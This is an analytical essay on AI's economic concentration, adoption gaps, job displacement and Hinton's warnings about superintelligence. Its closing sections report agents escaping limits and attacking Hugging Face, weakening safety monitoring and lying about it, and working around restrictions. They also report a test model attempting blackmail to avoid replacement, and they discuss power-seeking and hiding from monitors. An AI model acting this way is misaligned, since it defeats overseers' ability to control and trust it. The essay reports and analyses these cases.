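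UNCTAD's projection implies AI revenue of about $500 billion in 2026. This is hard to check because companies seldom report AI sales separately and have no common definition of them. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew by 48 per cent in the quarter ending in September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026). That is faster than the 38 per cent annual growth UNCTAD projects, which therefore does not look unrealistic for now. But Azure also sells ordinary storage and computing, and one company's growth rate cannot confirm a world total, still less show whether such growth can last until 2033.

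### Research spending and governance talks

A second figure has been misreported. UNCTAD's report states that 100 companies account for over 40 per cent of the world's business spending on research and development, but a news page from UNCTAD itself calls this a share of "global AI research and development". The figure covers research of every kind, including new drugs and car engines. Software and computer services made up about a quarter of the top 100's spending in 2022. About half of the top 100 have their headquarters in the United States and 13 per cent in China, and no other developing country has any.

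The same report, from April 2025, is the source of the claim that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, are missing from international discussions of AI governance. Later that year the General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue, which is open to all 193 member states, so the count no longer describes who may attend. But a small delegation with no AI specialists can attend a meeting without influencing it.

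### Is the North adopting AI twice as fast?

Okic reports Bogdan-Martin's claim that people in the global North are taking up generative AI "nearly twice as fast" as people in the South. Bogdan-Martin cited no source in her speech, but the phrase and the numbers match Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), published that January. In March, Lisa Monaco of Microsoft made nearly the same comparison on a panel with Bogdan-Martin (GZERO Media, 2026).

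Microsoft estimates that the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product rose by 1.8 percentage points in the North and 1.0 in the South between the first and second halves of 2025. "Nearly twice as fast" refers to these percentage-point gains. The relative growth rates were almost identical, at 7.9 per cent in the North and 7.6 per cent in the South, because the South started from a lower level.

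Later figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), except those for the second quarter, which come from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news story about Microsoft's next update. The growth rates below are calculated from the published shares.

| Period | North, share using AI | South, share using AI | Gain in points, North and South | Growth rate, North and South |
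|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | – | – |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 1.8 and 1.0 | 7.9% and 7.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 2.8 and 1.3 | 11.3% and 9.2% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 1.3 and 0.8 | 4.7% and 5.2% |

Over the whole period, the gap widened from 9.8 to 12.6 points, while the ratio between the two shares hardly changed, from 1.75 to 1.78. The gap in points is the better guide to how many people are going without. The ratio shows that the South is keeping pace from a lower start but not catching up.

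The data are estimates that Microsoft scales up from activity on its own platforms, adjusting for devices, operating systems and internet access. Coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The measure also counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses one all day.

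Much of the gap in AI use between North and South reflects differences in internet access and has little to do with AI companies. Microsoft puts internet access at 90 per cent in the North and 66 per cent in the South. Dividing AI use by internet access suggests that roughly 31 per cent of people online in the North use AI, against 23 per cent in the South, which narrows the gap from 12 points to about 7. Part of this narrowing results from Microsoft's method, since internet access is one of its adjustments. The South already has most of the users because it has far more people, and the UN's development programme (UNDP) puts nearly 70 per cent of the world's AI users in developing countries. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) nevertheless argues that slow adoption could widen inequality between countries.

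### Does concentration make countries more unequal?

UNCTAD, UNDP and the ITU all warn that it could. Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. AI will add a great deal to the income of those who sell it or use it well.
2. Few countries and companies can build it, and their lead sustains itself.
3. These builders will keep a large part of the gain.
4. Poorer countries will adopt AI more slowly, or get less out of it.
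5. AI will also erode the advantage of cheap labour, on which many poorer countries have relied.

The conclusion does not depend on every premise. Slow adoption or the loss of factory or call-centre work could each widen the gap between richer and poorer countries, even if all software were free. The gap could also widen without anyone becoming poorer in absolute terms, as long as richer countries gain more.

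There is good evidence that few can build leading models, but the evidence on adoption is mixed, for the reasons just given. UNCTAD's claim about cheap labour is plausible, but it is a warning about what labour-saving machines could do rather than evidence of what AI has done. The premise that builders will keep much of the gain is the easiest to dispute. A company can charge heavily for a unique product, but ten close competitors would force it to pass most of the benefit on to customers. Even then, some poor countries would mainly be buyers. According to UNCTAD's *Digital development enters the AI age* (2026), services that can be delivered digitally make up 56 per cent of the world's services exports but only 16 per cent of those from the least developed countries.

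"Inequality" is ambiguous in the same way as the adoption figures. If a country with an income of $2,000 per person grows by 5 per cent and one with $50,000 grows by 2 per cent, the poorer country gains $100 per person and the richer one $1,000. The gap in dollars widens, but the ratio falls from 25 to 24.3. Anyone who predicts a "great divergence" should say whether they mean the dollar gap or the ratio.

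### Free models and the World Bank's optimism

Open-weight models are a source of competition. Their developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. Many of the best-known open-weight models are Chinese. DeepSeek released its model in 2025 under a licence that permits almost any use, along with a free chatbot. Microsoft, a competitor, estimates that DeepSeek had 89 per cent of the market in China, 56 per cent in Belarus and 49 per cent in Cuba, and that people in Africa used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft attributes this to the price and to promotion by Huawei and other Chinese firms.

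This is strong evidence that a few American companies cannot charge what they like. When a capable model is free, the seller of a closed model can charge only for convenience and for whatever its model does better. It also shows that a newcomer can break into the loop between users, money and chips. But many of DeepSeek's African users probably use its free chatbot, which leaves the data and the computers with a foreign company. Someone who downloads the weights can keep the data at home but still needs machines to run the model, and most countries have few. Open weights therefore reduce the power of model owners more than that of data centre owners.

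The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* appeared in August, too late for the conference, and is the most hopeful of the official assessments. The Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) says that AI could let developing countries do in ten years what might otherwise take a hundred. Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026) quotes Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, as saying that these countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. The Bank wants them to adapt existing tools to local languages and institutions, and its summary of the report cautions that importing tools is not enough.

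The promise of a century's progress in a decade depends on governments closing gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and the quality of institutions. UNCTAD and the ITU point to much the same gaps, so the World Bank and its critics disagree less than the headlines suggest. The Bank is describing what AI could do if governments remove these obstacles, while its critics are describing the likely outcome if the obstacles remain. The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also lists market concentration among the risks. Even if poorer countries gain a lot from AI, other countries could gain more.

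### Using a model and shaping one

Bogdan-Martin distinguishes between shaping AI and merely consuming it. On that basis, one could reply to optimists that access to a model, even a free one, gives a country no say in how its developer builds it.

South Korea shows why this matters. The share of its working-age people using AI rose from 25.9 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 40.6 per cent a year later. Microsoft attributes the rise to government policy, a craze for AI-generated pictures and a great improvement in how well OpenAI's models handle Korean. On a benchmark based on the country's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Koreans depended on a company in California for this improvement, and the company had a commercial incentive to serve them because South Korea is the second-largest market for ChatGPT subscriptions. Speakers of languages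 with few paying users may wait longer for similar improvements.

Open weights help here, because a university or ministry can train a published model further on its own language, and the developer cannot take back copies already downloaded. But the university or ministry still cannot choose the original training data or decide whether the next version will be free. Open weights also do not change the general direction of research. UNCTAD cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson suggesting that companies tend to develop AI to replace workers more than to make them better at their jobs. If so, free access to models does little to help a country whose main export is its people's labour.

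Building a national model seldom makes sense for a poor country. A country can use AI widely without making the leading models. Norway ranks third in the world for AI use, while the United States, which leads in building AI, ranks 21st. A government short of money will usually get more from spending on reliable electricity and trained teachers. It can also gain some bargaining power by buying jointly with its neighbours and insisting on contracts that let it change supplier. The World Bank's approach, as Stanford Graduate School of Business summarises it, also aims to avoid "deepening dependence on any single supplier". A ministry that can move its tutoring programme to another model has some influence over price and terms, but no say in what the supplier trains its next model to do.

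## Hinton's argument that AI will replace jobs and retraining will not help

UNCTAD's warning about cheap labour concerns whole countries, while Hinton spoke in Geneva about individual workers. The record of his remarks is a few sentences from AFP.

According to AFP's story in Digital Journal, Hinton expects AI to make workers more productive in fields such as health care, where people always want more. He says AI can already do call centre work as well as people and will soon do it better, and no amount of retraining will counter that. Superintelligent AI, which would outperform the best humans at practically all intellectual work, could do any intellectual job. If the economy then created new jobs, AI would still be "a cheaper way to do them".

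The contrast between health care and call centres seems to assume that people want only so many calls answered, though AFP does not report this premise. On that assumption, the argument is that AI lets each worker produce more, so employers need fewer workers unless people want much more of the service, as with health care, in which case they get more of it and the workers stay. Those who lose their jobs could normally move to new kinds of work, but superintelligent AI would take that work too.

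Hinton had made similar predictions before. Burleigh (2025) reported in Fortune that he expected health care to withstand the job losses and only "very skilled" workers to keep their jobs elsewhere. In a CNN interview that December, which Fortune also covered (Ma, 2025), he again used call centres as his example of jobs AI can already replace and said many more would follow.

### Elasticity of demand

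The price elasticity of demand, *e*, measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If *e* is 0.4, a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by about 0.4 per cent. Suppose AI doubles what a worker produces in an hour, wages stay the same and competition forces employers to pass on the whole saving, so that the price halves. If the elasticity is constant, customers will buy 2^*e* times as much. Each unit takes half as much labour as before, so

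labour needed = 2^*e* × ½ = 2^(*e* − 1) times its former level.

If each worker produces twice as much, employment falls by about a third at *e* = 0.4 and rises by 41 per cent at *e* = 1.5. At *e* = 1, the two effects cancel out and employment stays the same.

The result depends on the price falling. If employers keep the saving as profit, customers have no reason to buy more and half the jobs disappear, whatever the elasticity. Elasticity also measures what somebody will pay for, which can be much less than what people need. A health ministry with a fixed budget behaves as if *e* were 1, buying twice as much care at half the price and employing the same number of staff. Poor countries need many nurses but often have no money to hire them, so a constant need for more care does not guarantee jobs there.

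A more serious limitation is that the formula assumes a person still works on every unit. If AI handles 80 per cent of calls without an agent, the number of calls must rise fivefold to keep the same number of agents busy. At 95 per cent it must rise twentyfold, and at 100 per cent no increase in calls would create work for agents. The same is true of medicine, where even unlimited demand for diagnoses would employ no doctors if software could make every diagnosis alone. Hinton's contrast therefore depends less on how much people want than on whether AI assists the worker or does the whole job.

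### What happened in a call centre

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of AI in customer support, looks at AI that assists workers. It uses data on 5,172 support agents whose employer introduced a conversational assistant that suggested replies, which agents could use or ignore. The employer introduced it in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those still waiting.

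Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. If the formula above applied, a 15 per cent gain would cut the number of agents by 8 per cent at *e* = 0.4 and raise it by 7 per cent at *e* = 1.5.

The study is weak evidence against Hinton, because the assistant it tested predates ChatGPT and he was talking about systems that need no human agent. Its results still give novices reason to worry, even though the tool helped them most. The study measured how well people worked after they were hired, but an employer whose agents each handle more calls can shrink the team by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anybody.

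### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records suggest that something like this is happening in the United States. In August 2026, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) updated a study of records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. It followed the same employers from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how easily language models could automate their tasks.

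They found no general loss of jobs. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed group. But the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups, while it grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, compared with 15 per cent lower a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

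The losses came from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. They were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to carry out tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. This pattern is more consistent with AI replacing some workers and assisting others than with a general slump.

The economists describe the gap but do not claim to have measured AI's effect. Between the most and least exposed groups, young people's employment growth differs by 18 percentage points. The difference falls to 9 points when they account for how many graduates each occupation employs, and to 8 when they add interest rates and home working, at which point chance could explain it. Adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect, since language models are good at the sort of knowledge that universities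 teach. But the gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and some of the divergence between occupations began before ChatGPT.

Critics have concentrated on the timing. Iscenko and Millet (2026), in a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, point out that almost half of the decline had occurred by June 2023. ChatGPT was then seven months old, and few employers had probably reorganised around it. Rising interest rates are an obvious alternative explanation. In their reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argue that rates affect employment in general but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. Their August update adds that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. These are good arguments against the interest-rate explanation, but they do not explain the speed of the first drop.

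Government records confirm the drop but do not establish its cause. *You’re (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, examines employment among workers aged 22 to 24 by industry and state. In the fifth of industry-state combinations most exposed to AI, their employment fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring dropped immediately. Monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. The timing does not clearly support either side, because the drop in hiring coincided with ChatGPT's release but came before most firms could have made much use of it.

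It is also unclear why AI would replace only the young. In *AI and jobs, again*, published on Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith objects that nobody would have predicted a "hiring bonanza for middle-aged customer service reps". He argues that some group does worse than the rest in any three years, and that it is too easy to blame AI afterwards. The August revision suggests that AI copies knowledge from textbooks and manuals more easily than knowledge people pick up on the job. This is plausible, but the explanation came after the result. If AI does call-centre work as well as people do, experienced agents should be losing their jobs too, so the data do not yet support Hinton's main example.

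Other studies have found little or no effect. A summary by the International Center for Law & Economics (2026) cites Danish government records showing that AI had essentially no effect on pay or hours in 11 heavily exposed occupations. It also cites researchers at Yale's Budget Lab, who found no meaningful link between a US industry's exposure to AI and its layoffs up to August 2025. However, a count of layoffs would miss employers who have stopped hiring. In a brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy, personnel executives report that AI's effect is clearer in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs. The brief also casts doubt on companies' claims that AI caused many of their layoffs, some of which correct for overhiring during the pandemic.

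### The missing white-collar jobs

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a US research group on careers and skills, and RAISE US, a new non-profit, gave a larger number. Its main finding was that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to employers not hiring, rather than to layoffs.

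The researchers calculated the 1.5 million figure by extending the 2005–2019 growth trend to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs, and subtracting the actual 31.9 million. This shortfall of about 4.5 per cent reflects anything that slowed office hiring after 2019, and the researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Their job advertisement figures are more specific evidence of AI's effect. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This modest fall is consistent with the payroll study's findings on who is affected.

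RAISE US, a co-author, has reason to find a serious problem that training can solve. *AI is plowing through the workplace*, an Associated Press story (Boak, 2026), reports that the group started with more than $500 million to spend on new forms of education and training. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic.

### Radiologists and mammograms

Hinton made an earlier prediction about radiologists in November 2016, when he said that hospitals should "stop training radiologists now" because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Those ten years have now passed. *crux research graph*, an anonymous website whose figures should be treated with some caution, reports that the number of practising US radiologists rose by 12 per cent, from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, though half of that period came before the prediction. More relevantly, the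 Mayo Clinic went from 260 radiologists to over 400, and American hospitals offered a record 1,478 training places in 2026. In 2025 Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly.

He was more accurate about the technology than about the jobs. By the end of 2025 US regulators had cleared 1,104 AI devices, according to the same site, but all of them assist a radiologist, who signs the report and is liable for it. Radiologists also do much besides reading scans, and their caseload grew by a quarter between 2018 and 2025. Hinton's remarks in Geneva improve on his 2016 forecast by allowing for growing demand of this kind. Legal responsibility and varied work protect call centre jobs less, because no law requires a licensed person to answer a question about a phone bill and answering questions is most of the job.

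A Swedish trial shows how AI can both improve care and save labour. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in The Lancet, compared two ways of screening about 106,000 women for breast cancer. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software estimated the risk first, so most scans needed only one reader and radiologists could concentrate on the suspicious ones. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common, though this difference could be due to chance. Interim results showed that AI cut the reading workload by 44 per cent.

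With that saving, the same radiologists could read about 1.8 times as many mammograms. But a screening programme invites women of certain ages at fixed intervals, and faster reading does not by itself change the schedule. Demand for this task is about as inelastic as demand for answered calls, so mammography needs fewer hours of reading. Radiologists keep their jobs because they have a backlog of other scans to read. "Health care" is too broad a category for Hinton's argument, because demand for many of its parts is limited even though demand for health care as a whole may be nearly unlimited.

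### Could people work alongside a better and cheaper AI?

The claim about superintelligent AI is different because no amount of demand would help workers if AI could also do every new intellectual job. Economists have long replied to such arguments with the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that someone who is worse at everything can still find work because the better worker cannot do everything at once.

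Suppose that in one hour a computer running AI can design 100 circuits or answer 10 calls, and a person can design 1 circuit or answer 5 calls. The computer is better at both, but it could design 10 circuits in the time it takes to answer a call, while the person could design only a fifth of one. So more gets done if the person takes the calls. If a circuit is worth $10, the computer's owner earns $1,000 an hour from design and would switch it to the phones only for more than $100 a call. The person can therefore charge up to $500 an hour before AI becomes cheaper, provided callers will pay that much.

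In general,

highest wage = *r* × *h* / *a*,

where *r* is what an hour of computing could earn elsewhere, *h* is the person's output per hour and *a* is the computer's. This is where Hinton's word "cheaper" needs care. AI that is better at every job is not necessarily cheaper at every job, as long as computing is scarce and has something more valuable to do.

Smith made this case in a 2024 essay, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. The argument's weak point is that *r* can fall. If companies keep building computers, the most valuable uses fill up and the next hour of computing is worth less. If that hour is worth $2, the same person can earn no more than $1. In Ricardo's example of trade between England and Portugal, Portugal's supply of workers was fixed, but a company can make more chips for as long as they pay for themselves.

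*We Won't Be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, models the long-run effects of AI that can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. As computing power grows, AI takes over all the work that economic growth depends on, and people may keep some of the less essential work. Wages approach the cost of the computing needed to reproduce what a person does, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Nearly all income would go to the owners of computers and other capital, but workers would not necessarily be poor, because a tiny share of a vast income can still be a decent wage.

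Comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage either. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but the work was soon worth less than their feed. Data centres could also bid up the price of the land and energy that workers need. A weaker version of Hinton's conclusion therefore still holds. Even if superintelligent AI leaves people with work to do, that work might not pay enough to live on, which for most people would be nearly as bad as having no work.

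His claim covers only "intellectual" jobs. Work such as plumbing and bathing patients would remain until robots could do it cheaply, and some customers will keep paying for teachers or musicians because they want a human. Such work might employ many people, but people displaced from office jobs would be competing for it.

### Does retraining fail?

AFP's sentence about retraining paraphrases Hinton and refers to call centres. It is probably right in the narrow sense that if AI answers calls better and more cheaply than any person, a course in answering calls will not save an agent's job. But people usually retrain to leave an occupation, and if health care always needs more people, as in Hinton's own example, some former agents can work there. Retraining is hopeless in general only if no other occupation needs people at a wage they can live on, which is the superintelligence case.

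Short of that, retraining still faces large practical obstacles. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need new jobs over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million depending mostly on how fast employers automate. The economy could create more jobs than it loses, with much of the growth in health care, construction and management. But only one in seven of these workers could move with little or no retraining, and the remaining 9 million or more would need a good deal of it. About 85 per cent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. Most of the declining jobs are among the worst paid, so the people who need the longest courses are often the least able to go without wages while they study, and income support during training would matter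 as much to them as the course.

*Sidetracked*, a Burning Glass Institute study of 1.3 million American careers, found that retraining for a related job with better prospects can cut the risk of a stalled career by as much as 86 per cent. People who choose to retrain may be more ambitious or have more savings than those who don't, so the retraining itself probably has a smaller effect. The study also concerns people with steady jobs and flat wages, and a call-centre agent whose whole occupation is shrinking has a harder move to make.

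Retraining also needs somebody to pay for the jobs it leads to. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents, has proposed using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. In terms of elasticity, the government would turn the need for these services into demand by funding them. This would work best in rich countries that tax AI companies, and it offers little to a country whose call centres serve foreign customers and which has no AI companies to tax.

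Retraining also does not suit young people looking for a first job, the group for whom the evidence of harm is strongest. These 22-year-olds have no old occupation to leave, and many have just finished a degree. If the payroll economists are right that AI competes mainly with knowledge from books, another course will give these graduates more of the knowledge AI competes with. They lack experience, which they can get only from an employer willing to hire them before their work is worth their pay.

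## Hinton's argument about coexisting with superintelligent AI

Hinton's argument about jobs assumes that superintelligent AI would do what its owners wanted, but elsewhere in the speech he questioned that assumption. According to AFP's story in Digital Journal, he said that people are building superintelligent AI without knowing whether they can coexist with it. He said there are "very few models" of a much more intelligent thing leaving a much less intelligent one free. But people "still have a lot of control", he said, so they can still take care to build AI they could live with. He said this makes the problem urgent, but "maybe one percent" of work on AI goes into making it safer.

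The urgency also depends on two assumptions that AFP does not report: that people's control will shrink as AI improves, and that research done now can help. Hinton is explicit about the second. *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) quotes him as saying in an interview for Channel 4 News that people could do many things to prevent extinction. His complaint about the 1 per cent is separate, since a field that spent 30 per cent of its effort on safety could still be too late.

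### How close is superintelligent AI?

No company has yet built superintelligent AI, but AI now does much of the work of building AI. In September, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). This trend could end in recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and develops its successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this as neither achieved nor inevitable. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the company's stock market filing that recursive self-improvement is the core of its business plan.

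The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates advanced AI, had access to internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this is too high, because researchers need computers to test their ideas and a company whose researchers speed up will give them more computing. He uses a simple model in which

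research progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the computing available for research. If AI multiplied labour by ten and computing stayed the same, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. If computing also grew tenfold, progress would be ten times as fast. Once Tadepalli counts the extra computing, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If Tadepalli is right, AI that improves itself would still speed up research, but the supply of chips would hold it back.

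Hinton's forecasts have been fairly steady. In July 2025 he feared that superintelligence would arrive in 2029, the date that the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted long ago. In October 2026 he said that people had only "a couple of years" to adapt (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the following month he and Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (getting AI to pursue what people want), both warned that time was running out. Others in the industry expect something similar. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, expects AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, a lower bar than superintelligence, within two to three years.

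Hinton's dates deserve some scepticism, because he admits that the timing of his 2016 forecast about radiologists was wrong "by about a factor of three". The same error would move 2029 to about 2037, which is still soon given that nobody knows how to solve the problem.

### Mothers, infants and tiger cubs

Hinton's claim about intelligence and freedom is an analogy with nature, and in 2025 he offered an exception. A baby is far less intelligent than its mother but largely controls what she does, because her instincts make her care about the baby. He therefore wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts", which GZERO Media (2025) describes as an alternative to trying to dominate AI.

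A mother keeps her baby alive, but she also decides where it goes and when it sleeps. An AI that cared for people as a mother does might keep them safe without giving them much of the freedom Hinton spoke of in Geneva. Unlike babies, people would not outgrow their dependence. Mothers also evolved to care for their babies, who carry their genes. AI has no such reason to care about people, so developers would have to train it to care, and nobody has shown how to do that reliably for a system more intelligent than its trainers.

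The rule rests on very little evidence. Only one species is far more intelligent than all the others, so almost all the evidence about how such a species treats less intelligent ones comes from human behavior. People farm chickens, protect whales and ignore most beetles. An animal's fate has depended on whether people found it useful, appealing or in the way. This supports Hinton's fear that people would live on AI's terms, but it doesn't show that those terms would be fatal.

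His other comparison is with a tiger cub. He used it in July 2025 at AI for Good, an ITU summit in Geneva, and Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) has the transcript. The cub is cuddly and fun to watch, but its owner "better worry a lot" about what happens when it grows up. The danger in this comparison is strength. A grown tiger is stronger than its keeper but less intelligent, which is why zoos can hold tigers behind bars. The keeper of a superintelligent AI would have no advantage in either strength or intelligence, so the comparison understates the danger Hinton fears.

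He also gave a technical reason for expecting AI to overtake people. Developers can run many copies of one neural network, train each on different data and then average what they have learned. Hinton estimates that a spoken sentence carries about 100 bits of information. Copies with a trillion connections each can share trillions of bits at a time, as much as ten billion sentences.

One objection is that AI, unlike tigers, did not evolve. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, made this case with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that animals want to survive and dominate because those drives helped their ancestors reproduce. AI never had to compete in that way, so intelligence alone should not give it the same drives.

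Hinton's answer is that the competition now comes from companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, reports that Hinton compared their race to build the smartest AI with the warfare between bands of apes that shaped human nature. The comparison is only partly convincing, because companies must also satisfy customers, who prefer products that do as they are told, and apes faced no such pressure. But customers can judge only the behaviour they see, which may be a poor guide to what a system would do with more power. "Designed" is also too strong a word for a neural network. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but training sets the weights, and nobody can reliably predict from the weights what the finished model will do.

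The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that AI researchers are creating "interactive fiction" that predicts what real beings would say, rather than creating beings. Lichtenberg suggests that much of the urgency disappears if Marcus is right. That concedes too much, because an agent can break into a computer without having experiences. Whether AI has experiences may still matter for how people should treat it.

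### How much control people still have

In 2026 some agents did break into computers. Constantin mentions an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, by agents that had escaped OpenAI's limits. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. ABC News reported that in two cases agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one agent then falsely denied doing so. Anthropic disclosed the same month that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

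Hinton was right in April that people had a lot of control over these systems, at least if control means being able to switch them off. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. But people were worse at knowing what their agents were doing. Some incidents took months to come to light, and others may have gone unnoticed.

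Hinton explained this sort of behaviour at AI for Good. He argued that an agent has to set itself subgoals, just as someone travelling from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport. Gaining power and avoiding being switched off help with almost any goal, so a capable agent will tend to seek both even if nobody trained it to. An agent that weakens its monitoring to finish a job fits this explanation on a small scale, but it may also simply be too persistent and have overly loose permissions. OpenAI suggested over-persistence as a possible cause but had no satisfying explanation. Better training and tighter permissions should fix the problem if persistence is the cause, but if Hinton is right, more capable agents may understand why their monitors are a problem and learn to hide from them.

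Hinton's favourite example, a language model that tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to turn it off, is weaker evidence. This happened in a test that Anthropic had built around a fictional company, and the test left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. The result shows that a model can produce such a plan without specific training in blackmail, but it gives little indication of how often one would do so in ordinary use.

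### One per cent of what?

AFP reports no source for Hinton's estimate that "maybe one percent" of work on AI goes to safety, and the wording suggests a guess. "Work on AI" could mean papers, people, money or computing. The main estimates of safety's share are all higher than his.

| What is counted | Period | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| Research articles on AI | 2017–2022 | 2% |
| Papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences | 2026 | 8.3% |
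| Staff of four leading AI companies | March 2026 | 3.4% |
| Anthropic's computing for research and development | 13–20 July 2026 | 6% |

The 2 per cent comes from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which counted about 30,000 safety articles over the six years. ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks new technologies, defined safety broadly, including gender bias and algorithmic fairness. The conference figure leaves fairness out but is four times as high, partly because it is more recent and covers a more select group of papers. A language model sorted those papers by title and abstract. They came only from ICLR and ICML, the two major conferences whose 2026 papers were available. In 2019 the share was 0.3 per cent.

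Published papers may also be an unrepresentative sample of a company's research. A smaller study, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026), classified what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published. Readers replied that leading companies rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable but are often happy to publish safety research. If so, safety's share of published work overstates its share of all their research. A count of papers can also understate safety's share, since Finke's missed a separate site where Anthropic posts much of its alignment research.

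The staff estimate comes from Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026). According to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, but did not define a safety job. The 11,000 include salespeople and lawyers. If only a third of them did research, the 373 would amount to about 10 per cent of the researchers. The number of safety staff also varied widely, from around 200 at OpenAI to two or three at xAI. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral.

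The computing figure is Anthropic's own estimate for a single week, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In the same week, AI-driven research and development used about 12 per cent. Both are shares of research computing. If half of a company's computers serve customers, 6 per cent of research computing is 3 per cent of the total. The figure also depends on what counts as safety, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions better makes it both safer and easier to sell. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose rules for classifying such work and audits to check that companies follow them. They think robust audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried to cheat. If they mean percentage points, the error would be as large as Anthropic's whole safety share.

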